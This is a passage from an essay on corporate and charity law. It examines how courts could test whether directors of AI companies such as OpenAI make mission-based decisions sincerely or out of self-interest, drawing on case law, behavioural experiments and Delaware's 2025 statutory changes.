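Only one other judge fully joined Sumption on this point, and the rest left it open. Lord Mance objected that the new question might be harder to answer, because directors' emails and discussions are likely to show their main purpose, but directors have probably never considered what they would have done without it. He also asked how certain a court would have to be that the decision would have been the same.

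Sumption's question is the natural one to ask about a board whose members profit from its decision. In Version B of the invented case, four of the seven directors each gain $8 million, and a judge would ask whether they would have released the product early without that money. English courts might be stricter, because Sumption suggested that a decision influenced by a personal interest might be set aside even if the interest was not decisive.

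The proper purpose rule itself would catch far fewer pretexts. The JKX board's power to suspend votes had one obvious purpose, so the judges could see that the board had used it for another. A company's power to release products is general. If the company's purpose is to benefit all of humanity, directors can connect almost any motive except private gain to that purpose. They can also fail to notice that private gain motivated them.

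### Believing what pays

The directors in these cases knew what they wanted, but psychologists and economists have found that people can reach a self-serving conclusion without noticing, or avoid learning facts that would make that conclusion uncomfortable.

Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, had people choose between two ways of sharing money with a stranger. One option paid the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and the other paid each of them $5. Of 19 choosers who saw these figures, 14 took the equal split. In a second version, choosers saw only their own payments, $6 or $5. There was an even chance that the stranger's payments were reversed, in which case the $6 option was better for both. The chooser could find out for free by clicking a button.

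Of 32 choosers, 14 did not click. In half the games the payments were the same as in the first version, and only 6 of the 16 choosers in those games took the equal split. Some people who would have shared fairly if they had known the facts seem to have preferred not to know them.

In another version, two people chose together, a little like a board, and the stranger received $1 only if both picked the selfish option. Either person could therefore guarantee the equal split, but 13 of 20 picked the selfish option.

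These were small groups, so replications matter. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) repeated the hidden-information experiment with stricter anonymity and controls for other explanations, and confirmed the result. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues) later combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. On average, 40% avoided the free information, and generous behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points. The effect is well established, at least in laboratories, though some people who don't click may be inattentive or lazy rather than looking for an excuse.

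The vote in the invented case is similar. The directors already know what early release is worth, and the safety tests would show how it might harm other people. Skipping the tests lets them avoid finding out. But the tests would take three months, so a director could have an honest reason to skip them, whereas clicking a button takes almost no time. A plaintiff would have a stronger argument if the directors had also ignored something quick to read, such as a ten-page memo from the company's own experts.

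Boards may hold on to biased beliefs more easily than individuals do. The essay *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* argues that people can maintain a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it.

People can judge fairness in their own favor even when they are rewarded for accuracy. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what the real judge had awarded and earned a bonus if the guess was accurate. Among students who knew their roles before reading the file, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged $18,555 more than the drivers'. The difference was $6,936 among students who learned their roles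 only after reading. In the first group, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second.

The students were paid for accuracy and guessed in private, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The order of events also mattered, which suggests that much of the bias arose because they already knew which side they wanted to win when they read the evidence. A director who owns shares likewise reads safety reports already knowing which conclusion they would prefer.

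Vagueness strengthens this tendency. In experiments on what he called elastic justification, published in the mid-1990s, Christopher Hsee found that a tempting but irrelevant consideration influenced people more when the proper criterion was uncertain than when it was exact. Babcock, Loewenstein and a colleague found something similar among Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards, which often set pay by looking at "comparable" districts. The districts the unions listed as comparable had higher average salaries than those the boards listed. The difference could be partly a bargaining tactic, so it is weaker evidence of sincere bias than the lawsuit experiment.

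The Disney test of bad faith mostly catches directors who know they are doing wrong. Owning shares may lead a director to believe sincerely that early access is good for humanity. He then does not know he is doing wrong, even though he would have decided differently without the shares.

Chandler quoted a 1988 Delaware decision that even someone acting in good faith may tend "to rationalize as right that which is merely personally beneficial". For that reason, he wrote, directors who adopt a rights plan must show more than subjective good faith. He also cited a judge who had listed other feelings that can lead directors astray, including hatred, envy, revenge and pride. This matters for AI companies because some of their leaders want to be remembered for building AGI more than they want money, and a court that looks only at directors' shareholdings will not detect that motive.

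The experiments cannot show whether a particular director was biased. Most people in the hidden-information experiment did click the button, and a plaintiff cannot win by showing that 40% of strangers would have avoided it. The stakes in laboratories are also small. Directors have lawyers, reputations and colleagues who might object, which could make them more careful, but they may also have millions of dollars at stake, which could make a convenient belief more tempting. The experiments are better evidence for choosing a standard of review than for deciding one case, and they give courts a reason not to let the result depend wholly on whether directors believed what they said.

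### Judges and hindsight

Judges have biases too. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 American federal magistrate judges for *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). Each judge read about a plaintiff who had appealed after a trial court punished him for misusing the legal system. The researchers told some judges that the appeals court had upheld the decision, others that it had overturned it, and others that it had asked for a milder punishment. They then asked every judge which result had been most likely in advance.

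Among judges told that the appeals court had upheld the decision, 81.5% said this had been the most likely result. Only 27.8% of those told that the court had thrown the decision out, and 40.4% of those told about the milder punishment, thought upholding it had been most likely. The facts of the case were identical for all three groups, so most of the difference must have come from the outcome they were told.

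A court reviewing a mission judgment usually also knows how the decision turned out. This hindsight can make an honest board look dishonest after a disaster and protect a dishonest board that was lucky. If the AI product has helped someone commit a massacre, the experts' request for more tests will look like an obvious warning, and the sentence about humanity in the minutes will look like a lie. If nothing has gone wrong, the same request will look like routine caution.

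Hindsight bias does not affect every kind of decision equally. In a later study, the same researchers asked more than 900 judges whether police had good enough grounds for a search. Judges who knew that the search had found evidence thought it had been more likely to succeed, but this knowledge had little effect on their rulings. Settled law on what counts as good grounds may have helped them. Judges have no comparable law on what benefits humanity, so hindsight would probably affect their rulings on that question more than in a search case.

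Judges can limit the effect of hindsight by relying on evidence from before the outcome. For example, later events could not change how urgently Miller needed capital in 1972.

### How much a good reason proves

Suppose a judge has to assess 200 boards whose directors gained from decisions they made in the name of a mission. Half are sincere, meaning that their directors would have made the same decision without the gain. The other half are self-interested, meaning that their directors would have decided differently, whatever they believe about themselves. Before hearing any evidence, the judge should think each board has an even chance of being sincere.

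Now each board gives its reason. Suppose the purpose is as vague as OpenAI's. Nearly every board can find a reason that fits it, so 95 of the sincere boards do so and 90 of the self-interested ones. The judge hears a fitting reason from 185 boards, of which 95 are sincere:

95 ÷ (95 + 90) = 51%

The reason has moved the chance of sincerity from 50% to 51%, which is practically nothing.

With a narrow purpose, such as running a hospital in a particular town, self-interested boards have more difficulty. Suppose only 30 of them can find a reason that fits:

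95 ÷ (95 + 30) = 76%

Under the narrow purpose, a fitting reason is some evidence of sincerity, because a board with the wrong motive would usually have been unable to give one. The lack of a fitting reason is also stronger evidence of self-interest than it is under the vague purpose. Under the narrow purpose, 75 boards have no fitting reason, and 70 of them are self-interested. Under the vague purpose, only 15 boards have none, and 10 of those are self-interested, so the judge catches 10 self-interested boards instead of 70.

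These figures are invented, and real judges do not start from even odds. Under the business judgment rule, they in effect start with a strong presumption that directors are sincere. But a different starting point does not make the reason more informative. If 80% of boards are sincere, hearing a reason that fits the vague purpose raises the probability that a particular board is sincere to about 81%.

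The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much more or less often sincere boards produce it than self-interested ones. Suppose the judge finds that a board never considered any alternative, and that this is true of 20% of sincere boards and 60% of self-interested ones, whatever reasons they give. Among the 185 boards with a fitting reason, 19 sincere boards and 54 self-interested ones would have considered no alternative. The finding therefore lowers the chance that a board with a fitting reason is sincere from 51% to 26%. A judge assessing sincerity should focus less on the directors' explanation and more on facts that a self-interested board would find hard to arrange.

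### Evidence that is harder to arrange

Private records can be the most informative, because people write them for a different audience. In October 2007 Buckmaster noted that a lawsuit by eBay would be a "david-vs-goliath battle which could be good PR". That does not prove he wanted to punish eBay, but he probably would not have put it in the minutes. Private records also date from before the outcome, so hindsight cannot alter them. But careful directors stop writing things down. Before Miller's directors acted, lawyers advised them on the only acceptable reason, and the records showed that reason. An incriminating file is therefore strong evidence of pretext, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of sincerity.

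Departures from usual practice are harder to hide. Miller's directors issued shares although their company normally borrowed. Craigslist adopted a rights plan although such plans are rare at private companies, and Chandler knew of no earlier Delaware ruling on one at a company with so few stockholders. In the invented case, a judge would ask how long the company had tested its previous products. If it had always allowed three months, and skipped them only for the product worth $8 billion, the directors would need to explain why. They might have a good reason, such as a competitor about to release something similar. A young company may have too little history for a useful comparison.

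Decisions against interest are the best evidence in a board's favour, because few self-interested people repeatedly give up money for a mission. Newmark and Buckmaster had spent years refusing revenue that most owners would have taken, so their belief in community service was easy to credit. A board that had once delayed a profitable product for safety would deserve similar credit, especially if nobody outside was watching. But this credit applies to the mission in general, and people who believe deeply in a cause can still make a particular decision out of anger. For that reason, it did not save craigslist's rights plan.

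A judge can also look for options that the directors never considered. Chandler faulted Newmark and Buckmaster for not comparing the rights plan with other strategies. Justice Fried similarly criticized the New York hospital board for deciding to sell before asking whether the hospital could survive. The invented board could have released the product to a limited group of users while the tests continued, or run the most important test in two weeks. A board that cared about both early access and safety would probably have asked about such compromises, but a sincere board in a hurry might not have, so the judge should consider how much time it had. Once boards know that judges look for alternatives, they will start listing some in the minutes just so they can reject them.

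When the purpose is vague, the most useful evidence may be how well the decision fits the reason the directors give for it. Directors cannot defend a particular decision by repeating that it benefits humanity. If a judge presses them, they have to say how, and their answer will be narrower than the mission. Suppose the invented board says that early release will bring the product's benefits to people who cannot afford existing services. The judge can then look at the price, the countries where the company launched the product, and the first customers. If the company sold it only to three investment banks for the first year, she has good reason to doubt the explanation, without deciding whether early access is good for humanity.

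A judge can tell a sincere mission judgment from a pretext only if the directors have to give a reason and the judge may test it. The business judgment rule requires neither, as the case about the Cubs' stadium lights showed. In Version A, where no director owns shares, the board would probably never have to say more than its one sentence in the minutes. In Version B, if the four directors with shares must prove entire fairness, they will have to explain their decision, and a judge can compare the explanation with the price list.

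## Is it enough to exclude directors with a personal stake?

A judge who could trust a board's directors would not need to test their reasons. Courts treat jurors this way. Someone who owns shares in the defendant cannot serve on the jury, but judges seldom ask how a jury with no stake in the case reached its verdict. A court that treated directors the same way would check whether those who made a judgment about the mission had a personal stake in it, but would not review the judgment itself.

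### The case for checking only who decided

Nobody can prove which release date for an AI product is best for humanity, but a judge can learn from the company's records which directors owned shares. If the directors who voted had nothing to gain personally from any date, they presumably chose the one they thought best. They may have been wrong, but the judge has no better way to find the right answer. She can leave decisions about the mission to them and still stop directors from using the mission to enrich themselves.

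Excluding directors with a personal stake also makes sincere decisions more likely, which questioning them does not. In the example of the 200 boards, the directors' reasons hardly helped the judge to identify the 100 self-interested boards. If 80 of those 100 had handed the decision to colleagues with no stake, who then decided on the merits, the judge would have started with 180 sincere decisions out of 200, or 90%.

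Excluding directors with a personal stake is enough only if directors go wrong mainly because of money and those without a stake have the power to carry out what they decide.

### How a conflict leads to a fairness trial

Delaware judges discount directors who have a personal stake in a decision. They also discount directors who depend on someone with a stake or are too close to that person to judge freely. If the remaining directors are not a majority of the board, the board usually has to prove entire fairness.

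The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). The Signal Companies owned 50.5% of UOP, an industrial company, and in 1978 offered to buy the rest for $21 a share. Two of UOP's directors, Charles Arledge and Andrew Chitiea, were also directors of Signal. They used UOP's information to write a study for Signal, which found that any price up to $24 would be a good investment. Paying $24 instead of $21 would have lowered Signal's return only from 15.7% to 15.5% and given UOP's other stockholders about $17 million more. Arledge and Chitiea never showed the study to UOP's outside directors, and the board accepted $21 within four business days.

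The court held that directors on both sides of a deal must show "the most scrupulous inherent fairness of the bargain". It said that a judge weighs two aspects of fairness together. Fair dealing concerns how the deal came about, including its timing, who proposed it, how the parties negotiated and what they disclosed. Fair price concerns what the company was worth. Most of the minority stockholders had voted for the deal, but their vote did not help Signal because they had not seen the study either. When the case went back to the trial court, the judge awarded them $1 a share.

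In a footnote, the Supreme Court said the result could have been "entirely different" if UOP had set up a committee of outside directors to bargain with Signal. Boards have relied on such committees ever since. When only some directors have a conflict, approval by the disinterested directors normally restores the business judgment rule.

A controlling stockholder's influence is harder to remove, because he may be able to replace the committee's members. In 1994 the court held that, in a buyout by a controller, a good committee only shifted the burden of proof to the plaintiff. From 2014 a controller could get the protection of the business judgment rule by agreeing at the outset to both a committee and a vote of the other stockholders. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes this combination as the only safe harbor before the law changed.

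### What Delaware changed in 2025

Section 144 of Delaware's corporation statute dates from 1967. In its old form, it kept a deal from being void merely because of a conflict of interest, but a judge could still examine whether the deal was fair. By 2025, several companies had left Delaware or threatened to, partly because of rulings against controlling stockholders. The Delaware General Assembly responded that March with Senate Bill 21, *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025).

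| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's deal with the company, other than a buyout | Committee and stockholder vote | Either one |
| Controller's buyout of the other stockholders | Committee and stockholder vote | Both still needed |
| Members of the committee | All had to be independent in fact | At least two, all of whom the board has found disinterested; a majority of those who really are must approve |
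| Who counts as a controller | Owner of more than half the votes, or anyone who in fact controlled the company | Owner of more than half, anyone entitled to choose most of the board, or owner of at least a third who also has equivalent power and runs the business |
| Proof that a listed company's director has a conflict | Specific facts that raise a reasonable doubt | "Substantial and particularized facts", if the board has found her independent under stock-exchange rules |
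| Effect of following the procedure | Lenient review | No court order against the deal and no damages for breach of duty |

The one-third voting threshold matters for companies with a dominant chief executive. In 2024 the Court of Chancery treated Elon Musk as Tesla's controller for the purposes of his pay, although he held only 21.9% of the votes. He would not have been a controller under the new definition.

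The act also defines the conflicts that disqualify a director. She has a material interest if she would gain something, or avoid losing something, that the stockholders generally would not, and if this "would reasonably be expected to impair the objectivity" of her judgment. A "familial, financial, professional, employment, or other relationship" with an interested person disqualifies her if it would have the same effect. Neither definition is limited to money. But the fact that an interested person nominated or elected a director is not "of itself" evidence of a conflict.

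A stockholder of Clearway Energy challenged the act after alleging that the company's majority stockholder had made it overpay for an asset, according to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*. His lawyers argued that the legislature had taken away the Court of Chancery's historic power to give relief for breaches of duty and had wiped out stockholders' existing claims. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway*. The justices held that the act changed when the Court of Chancery could grant relief but left it able to hear the claims. They also pointed to older laws that limited remedies, including the one that lets companies free directors from damages for carelessness, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144’s Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026).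 The court decided only that the legislature had the power to pass the act, without judging whether the act's test of independence is a good one.

### The chairman's $50 million

The new test of independence was first applied in a dispute over pay. In October 2024 Fidelity National Financial, a title-insurance company, agreed to give its founder and chairman, William Foley, $50 million in shares to keep him for three more years. Foley had asked for $60 million. Two directors studied market data and thought $44 million was in line with it. One of them, Cary Thompson, then negotiated the $50 million. The compensation committee approved the grant, with Thompson abstaining, and passed it to two other directors, who agreed by email. At the same meeting the committee gave each outside director an extra $100,000 in shares.

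A stockholder sued over both awards. Will (2026), in *Ayers v. Foley*, dismissed the claim about the $50 million. She read "substantial" to require facts important enough to suggest a real conflict, and held that many trivial facts would not suffice. Director pay, shared board seats, business relationships and joint investments in sports teams were not enough, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty*. Ten years earlier, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted a director's independence because she and her husband co-owned a plane with the company's controlling stockholder.

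The claim about the directors' own pay survived because directors who set their own pay are plainly interested and no stockholder vote had approved these amounts, so entire fairness applied. Directors of this company may have to justify the $100,000 they gave themselves but not the $50 million they gave their chairman. The rule makes more sense if the danger is directors paying themselves than if it is directors finding it hard to refuse a powerful colleague.

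The safe harbor is not automatic. In August 2026 the same court refused to apply it at an early stage of *Dodiya v. Franklin*, a case about the sale of Whole Earth Brands. The buyer was an investment vehicle controlled by the father of the company's former chief executive. The board knew that the son had leaked confidential information to his father, but still sent him papers from the committee handling the sale. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* reports that the court thought this could amount to reckless indifference. It also reports that the court gave little weight to old ties. One director had earned more than $12 million in a job connected with the company's executive chairman, but the court found that relationship, which ended in 2014, "particularized, but insubstantial".

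### California's rules for charities

California regulates conflicts at charities partly by limiting who can sit on the board. Under section 5227 of its Corporations Code, no more than 49% of a charity's directors may be "interested persons", meaning people the charity has paid for work in the past twelve months and their close relatives. Reasonable fees for serving as a director do not count. A board of seven can therefore have three interested persons.

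Section 5233 covers deals in which a director has a material financial interest. Such a deal counts as self-dealing unless the Attorney General or a court approves it, or the directors can show that:

- the charity made the deal for its own benefit;
- the terms were fair and reasonable to the charity;
- a majority of the directors in office approved it in advance, knowing the facts and without counting the interested director's vote;
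- after reasonable investigation, they concluded that the charity could not get better terms with reasonable effort.

In an emergency, a committee can approve the deal first if the full board confirms it at its next meeting. A director who breaks the rule may have to hand over his profits.

Delaware's amended statute accepts either a proper approval or a fair deal, while California usually requires both. But California's rules cover pay and contracts. In Version B of the invented case, four directors own shares in a company that the charity controls. Those shares do not make them "interested persons" under section 5227, and releasing a product to the public is not a deal between the charity and its directors, so a plaintiff would have to rely on the general duty of loyalty. It is unclear how far California's rules bind OpenAI's nonprofit, which is a Delaware corporation.

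### One vote short of a majority

In Version C, three of the seven directors owe their positions to a chief executive who owns shares. If the directors serve stockholders, every stockholder shares his gain from early release, so he has no material interest under section 144 and the three directors' loyalty to him creates no conflict. If they serve a charity's public, his gain is private, and a judge might well find that the three lack independence, but she would still defer to the other four.

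A minority can have a lot of influence, though. Suppose that each of the other four has a 30% chance of voting for immediate release, after considering it on the merits, and that they make up their minds separately. The chief executive's three will vote for it whatever happens, so the board releases the product unless all four of the others vote no:

1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 76%

If all seven directors had judged the question on the merits, the chance of at least four votes for release would have been about 13%. The true effect of a solid bloc could be smaller, because real directors talk to each other and the bloc may put the others on guard, but a head count of the board does not detect it.

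A judge could ask how the four had voted. If only one of them voted with the chief executive's three, most of the directors who approved the decision were beholden to him. Section 144's safe harbor has a useful rule, which requires the votes of a majority of the *disinterested* directors. At least three of the four would have to support release, which would happen about 8% of the time in this example. A charity could adopt this rule for every decision in which its chief executive has a stake, without waiting for a court to find a conflict.

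### Motives other than money

Strine, when he was a judge of the Court of Chancery, warned that money is not the only thing that can bias a director. Oracle, the software company, had asked two Stanford professors on its board to investigate other directors accused of insider trading. The accused directors included another Stanford professor and major donors to the university. Neither investigator stood to gain financially, but in 2003 Strine held that, given these ties, they had not proved their independence.

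The Oracle committee had the burden of proof, which most directors do not. Even so, the case shows that a judge can consider loyalty and social pressure if she can trace them to a particular person or institution. A director's desire to be remembered, beat a competitor or stay in charge is harder to trace, because no outsider needs to reward the director for it.

OpenAI's founders worried about control before any of them had shares in it. In September 2017, during talks about a for-profit company, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and told Altman that he and Brockman did not understand "why the CEO title is so important to you". The email later became public through litigation.

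Altman still holds no direct equity in OpenAI, and his only indirect holding is what he calls a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old investment in Y Combinator, a start-up investor. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports an interview in which he said he regretted this, because people distrust a chief executive who has no shares. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted interesting, important work and to leave a mark. A rule that counted only shares in OpenAI would class him among the most disinterested people in the company. It would also miss his stakes in companies such as Helion Energy, which emerged at the *Musk* trial, though section 144 would apply to a deal with one of them.

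Shared convictions are different from a personal stake, because a charity needs directors who believe in its mission. In *Simeone*, the court declined to disqualify directors for their beliefs. Doing so would leave charities to people who did not care what happened to them. The risk is that a board that chooses its own successors will pick people who agree with it, leaving no one to object even when no director has a personal stake.

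### The dismissal of Sam Altman

When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial interests in the subsidiary. Those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Three of the four, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outside directors with no equity. The fourth, Sutskever, had a stake and was putting its value at risk. The board's announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work.

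More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many had expected to sell some of their shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days the directors had agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined him.

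The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. After interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved too quickly, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

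Toner and McCauley described the decision differently in a 2024 article in *The Economist*. They argued that the board's duty was to the mission and that it could not oversee Altman, and they concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". The two accounts overlap, because directors who think that the chief executive is misleading them cannot tell whether he is serving the mission. A loss of trust can therefore be a good mission reason for dismissing him. WilmerHale worked for a board that included Altman's supporters by the end, and OpenAI never published the full report. But the report's finding that the dismissal was lawful is fairly credible, because it did not help the people who had brought Altman back.

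If someone had sued over the dismissal, the directors would probably have won under the business judgment rule. Winning would not have changed the outcome, because a court can only protect a disinterested board's decision from legal challenge and cannot make the staff stay. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they depended on employees and investors who had large stakes and whom no conflict rule excluded. Better preparation might have helped, since the board had no permanent successor ready and gave the staff little explanation.

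### Two boards with nine directors in common

OpenAI has since added directors. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to its own board and the company's. In September the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its own board only. These appointments bring the Foundation's board to eleven people, and nine of them also vote on the company's board:

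| Role | Directors |
|---|---|
| Vote on both boards | Sam Altman, Bret Taylor (chair of both), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince |
| Vote on the Foundation's board only and observe the company's | Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano |

OpenAI describes all the directors it had before these appointments, except Altman, as independent. Before the 2025 restructuring, it said that independent directors held no equity. There seems to be no public list of the current directors' holdings. Some have business ties that such a list would not include. Taylor co-founded Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, and BNY is an OpenAI customer.

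Even if none of the independent directors owns a share, the charity they run has a very large stake. The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including rights to more shares, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Suppose the charity in the invented case owns 26% of the company, as the Foundation did in October 2025. Its share of the $8 billion from immediate release would be about $2.1 billion, roughly fifty times the $41 million that OpenAI's nonprofit awarded in grants in 2025. A director without any shares could vote to skip the tests because she sincerely wants that money to pay for hospitals and research, and no conflict rule would stop her, since she gains nothing herself.

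The overlap also puts the nine shared directors in a similar position to Arledge and Chitiea in *Weinberger*, who owed duties to both Signal and UOP. The Foundation can appoint the company's whole board, so it appears to be a controlling stockholder under section 144. If it made the company give up profit for the mission, an investor might argue that the charity had taken a benefit the other stockholders did not share. The company's status as a PBC would be a good answer, and OpenAI has agreed to a separate rule on safety. But an investor could use conflict law, which was designed to protect investors, against the charity.

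The overlap does help the Foundation, because directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing and the Foundation does not need to ask for information it might not get. But Inside Philanthropy notes that Altman's double role has raised some of the sharpest questions about the charity's independence. Moving him off the Foundation's board would settle those questions, and the Foundation would lose little, since he could still attend meetings when the other directors wanted to hear from him.

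### Excluding the people who know most

The people who understand an AI system best usually work for the company that built it and own shares in that company. A board without them may not know which safety tests matter, and it can become more dependent on what insiders choose to tell it. The directors who dismissed Altman had this problem. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

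The usual answer is to let interested people give information but not vote. Section 144 allows an interested director to attend the meeting and help negotiate, as long as the disinterested directors know about his interest and approve the deal. But whoever prepares the options has a lot of influence over the choice. Thompson did not vote on Foley's grant, but he had negotiated the $50 million that the directors voted on. At the Manhattan hospital, the investment bank that described the rival offers to the board would earn a fee only from a sale.

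Expert directors without a stake exist, but they are rare. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since worked on evaluating advanced models for the US government. The Foundation gains his expertise, but the government loses some of it, because he has agreed to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government job. A former employee may also have kept shares, so a board that recruits one should ask about this.

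In Version B, the three directors without shares could decide on the release alone. They would need to hear from the engineers who had asked for three months of tests, including those who own shares. An engineer with shares who asks for a delay is more believable because she is arguing against her own interest. An executive with shares who says the tests are unnecessary deserves more suspicion, and the three directors could pay an outside laboratory to check his claim. Without a budget for that, they would have to rely on the word of the people they were supposed to replace.

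## Who can bring a case, and how often anyone does

A rule that excludes directors with a personal stake has no effect if the board ignores it and nobody can take the matter to court. Every standard of review has the same weakness, because a judge applies one only after someone with standing, the legal right to bring that particular case, has sued.

### Who can sue a charity's directors

The beneficiaries of a family trust can sue a trustee who misuses their money. A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous and vaguely defined to sue, so the state attorney general sues on the public's behalf. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), the Supreme Court of California explained why fellow trustees may sue too.

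Three of the 26 trustees had sued the other 23 to stop the college from becoming a conventional medical school. The Attorney General had looked at the plan and decided not to act, because he thought the changes "would not be detrimental to the public interest". He also argued that nobody else had the right to sue.

Justice Traynor, writing for the majority, disagreed on both points. The college could use its assets only for the purposes for which it had received them, so the Attorney General had applied the wrong test. Traynor also gave practical reasons for letting trustees sue. An attorney general may never hear about misconduct at a charity, may not know the charity well enough to see why it matters, and has other work to do. A fellow trustee is likely to hear about it first. Courts worry about exposing charities to harassing lawsuits, but a charity has only a few trustees, and they are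 already responsible for running it. Justice McComb dissented because California's statutes gave the job to the Attorney General and mentioned nobody else.

In a dispute over a board's judgment about its mission, a fellow director is probably the most useful plaintiff, because she was present when the board decided. But if the board removes her, she may lose the ability to sue. OpenAI's original bylaws let the sitting directors remove another director, and a federal judge dismissed Musk's self-dealing claim partly because he had left the board.

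Anyone else generally needs what the California Court of Appeal called a "special and definite interest" in the charity in *Hardman v. Feinstein* (1987). Outsiders can sometimes sue, as the patients of Sibley Memorial Hospital did. But an interest that everyone shares is not special, so almost nobody has a special interest in a charity whose purpose is to benefit all of humanity.

*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) reports that almost half the states, including California, also let donors sue. Musk was allowed to sue but lost because he had sued too late.

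### Who can sue a PBC's directors

Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders who want to enforce a PBC's balancing duty must together hold at least 2% of the shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, holding $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. The people named in the mission cannot sue to enforce the duty.

Before the 2020 amendments, the ownership threshold in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) applied only to suits that stockholders bring on the company's behalf, so someone with a single share might have tried to sue in her own name. The threshold now covers every type of action.

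The exception for listed companies matters more than the 2% threshold. Chan Loui notes that OpenAI's April 2025 funding round valued the company at $300 billion. At that valuation, a 2% stake is worth $6 billion. If OpenAI were a listed PBC, stockholders who together held $2 million of its stock could sue.

Before a PBC lists its shares, they mostly belong to founders, staff and large investors, who have the least reason to complain that the company favors profit over its mission. After it lists, a few people committed to the mission can pool their savings and buy enough shares to sue, but investors who think the board cares too much about the mission can do so just as easily.

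The OpenAI Foundation holds far more than 2% of the company and has a duty to the mission, so on paper it is the ideal plaintiff. But it has no need to sue the company's board, because it can replace the board's members, and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on that board.

B Lab's model act lets a slightly wider group sue. In its usual form, a director, stockholders with 2% of the shares, or anyone else the company names in its articles or bylaws can start a benefit enforcement proceeding. A company that wanted outsiders to enforce its mission could name its employees or a safety organisation, but it has little reason to, since it would have to pay lawyers to defend the suits.

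### What a stockholder can find out before suing

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute provides a right to inspect a company's records before suing. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* had not used it, and according to the law firm Akerman, the court repeatedly held the omission against them.

Judges had steadily extended the right to inspect company records from minutes and board papers to emails and text messages, some of them many years old, according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). Companies complained about the number of requests and the burden of answering them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) reports that some inspections "almost mimicked full-blown discovery", the exchange of evidence that normally comes later in a lawsuit. In March 2025 the legislature cut back the right in the same act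 that rewrote section 144.

The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* now contains a closed list. A stockholder with a proper purpose can see:

- the charter and bylaws;
- the minutes of board and committee meetings, and the materials the directors received for their decisions;
- three years of annual financial statements, stockholder minutes and communications to stockholders;
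- the questionnaires in which directors and officers answer questions about their independence;
- certain agreements between the company and its stockholders.

If the company kept no minutes, a judge can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. For anything else, the stockholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is necessary.

In the invented case, this list would give a stockholder the minutes with their one sentence about humanity. She would also get the experts' request for three months of tests, if someone had given it to the board. She would not get the email in which a director says the decision is about the $8 billion, and it is hard to prove you need an email you do not know exists. At the Manhattan hospital, the list would have included the one page of minutes but not the 26 pages of staff notes.

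The legislature's concern was reasonable because inspecting years of emails is expensive and most suspicions come to nothing. The new list also rewards boards for keeping thorough records. But it gives directors a reason to write guarded minutes and have their frank discussions elsewhere. Informal records were the best evidence of pretext in the craigslist case, and stockholders can now usually get them only after a judge has refused to dismiss their suit.

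A company's own director has much wider access to its records. She can examine the listed records and "other corporate records" for any purpose reasonably related to her position. If she had voted against releasing the product, she could read the email and learn what had happened. She still could not sue to enforce the balancing duty unless she, or stockholders who joined her, owned enough shares. In California, a charity's director in the same position could rely on *Holt* to sue.

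### The people who watch charities

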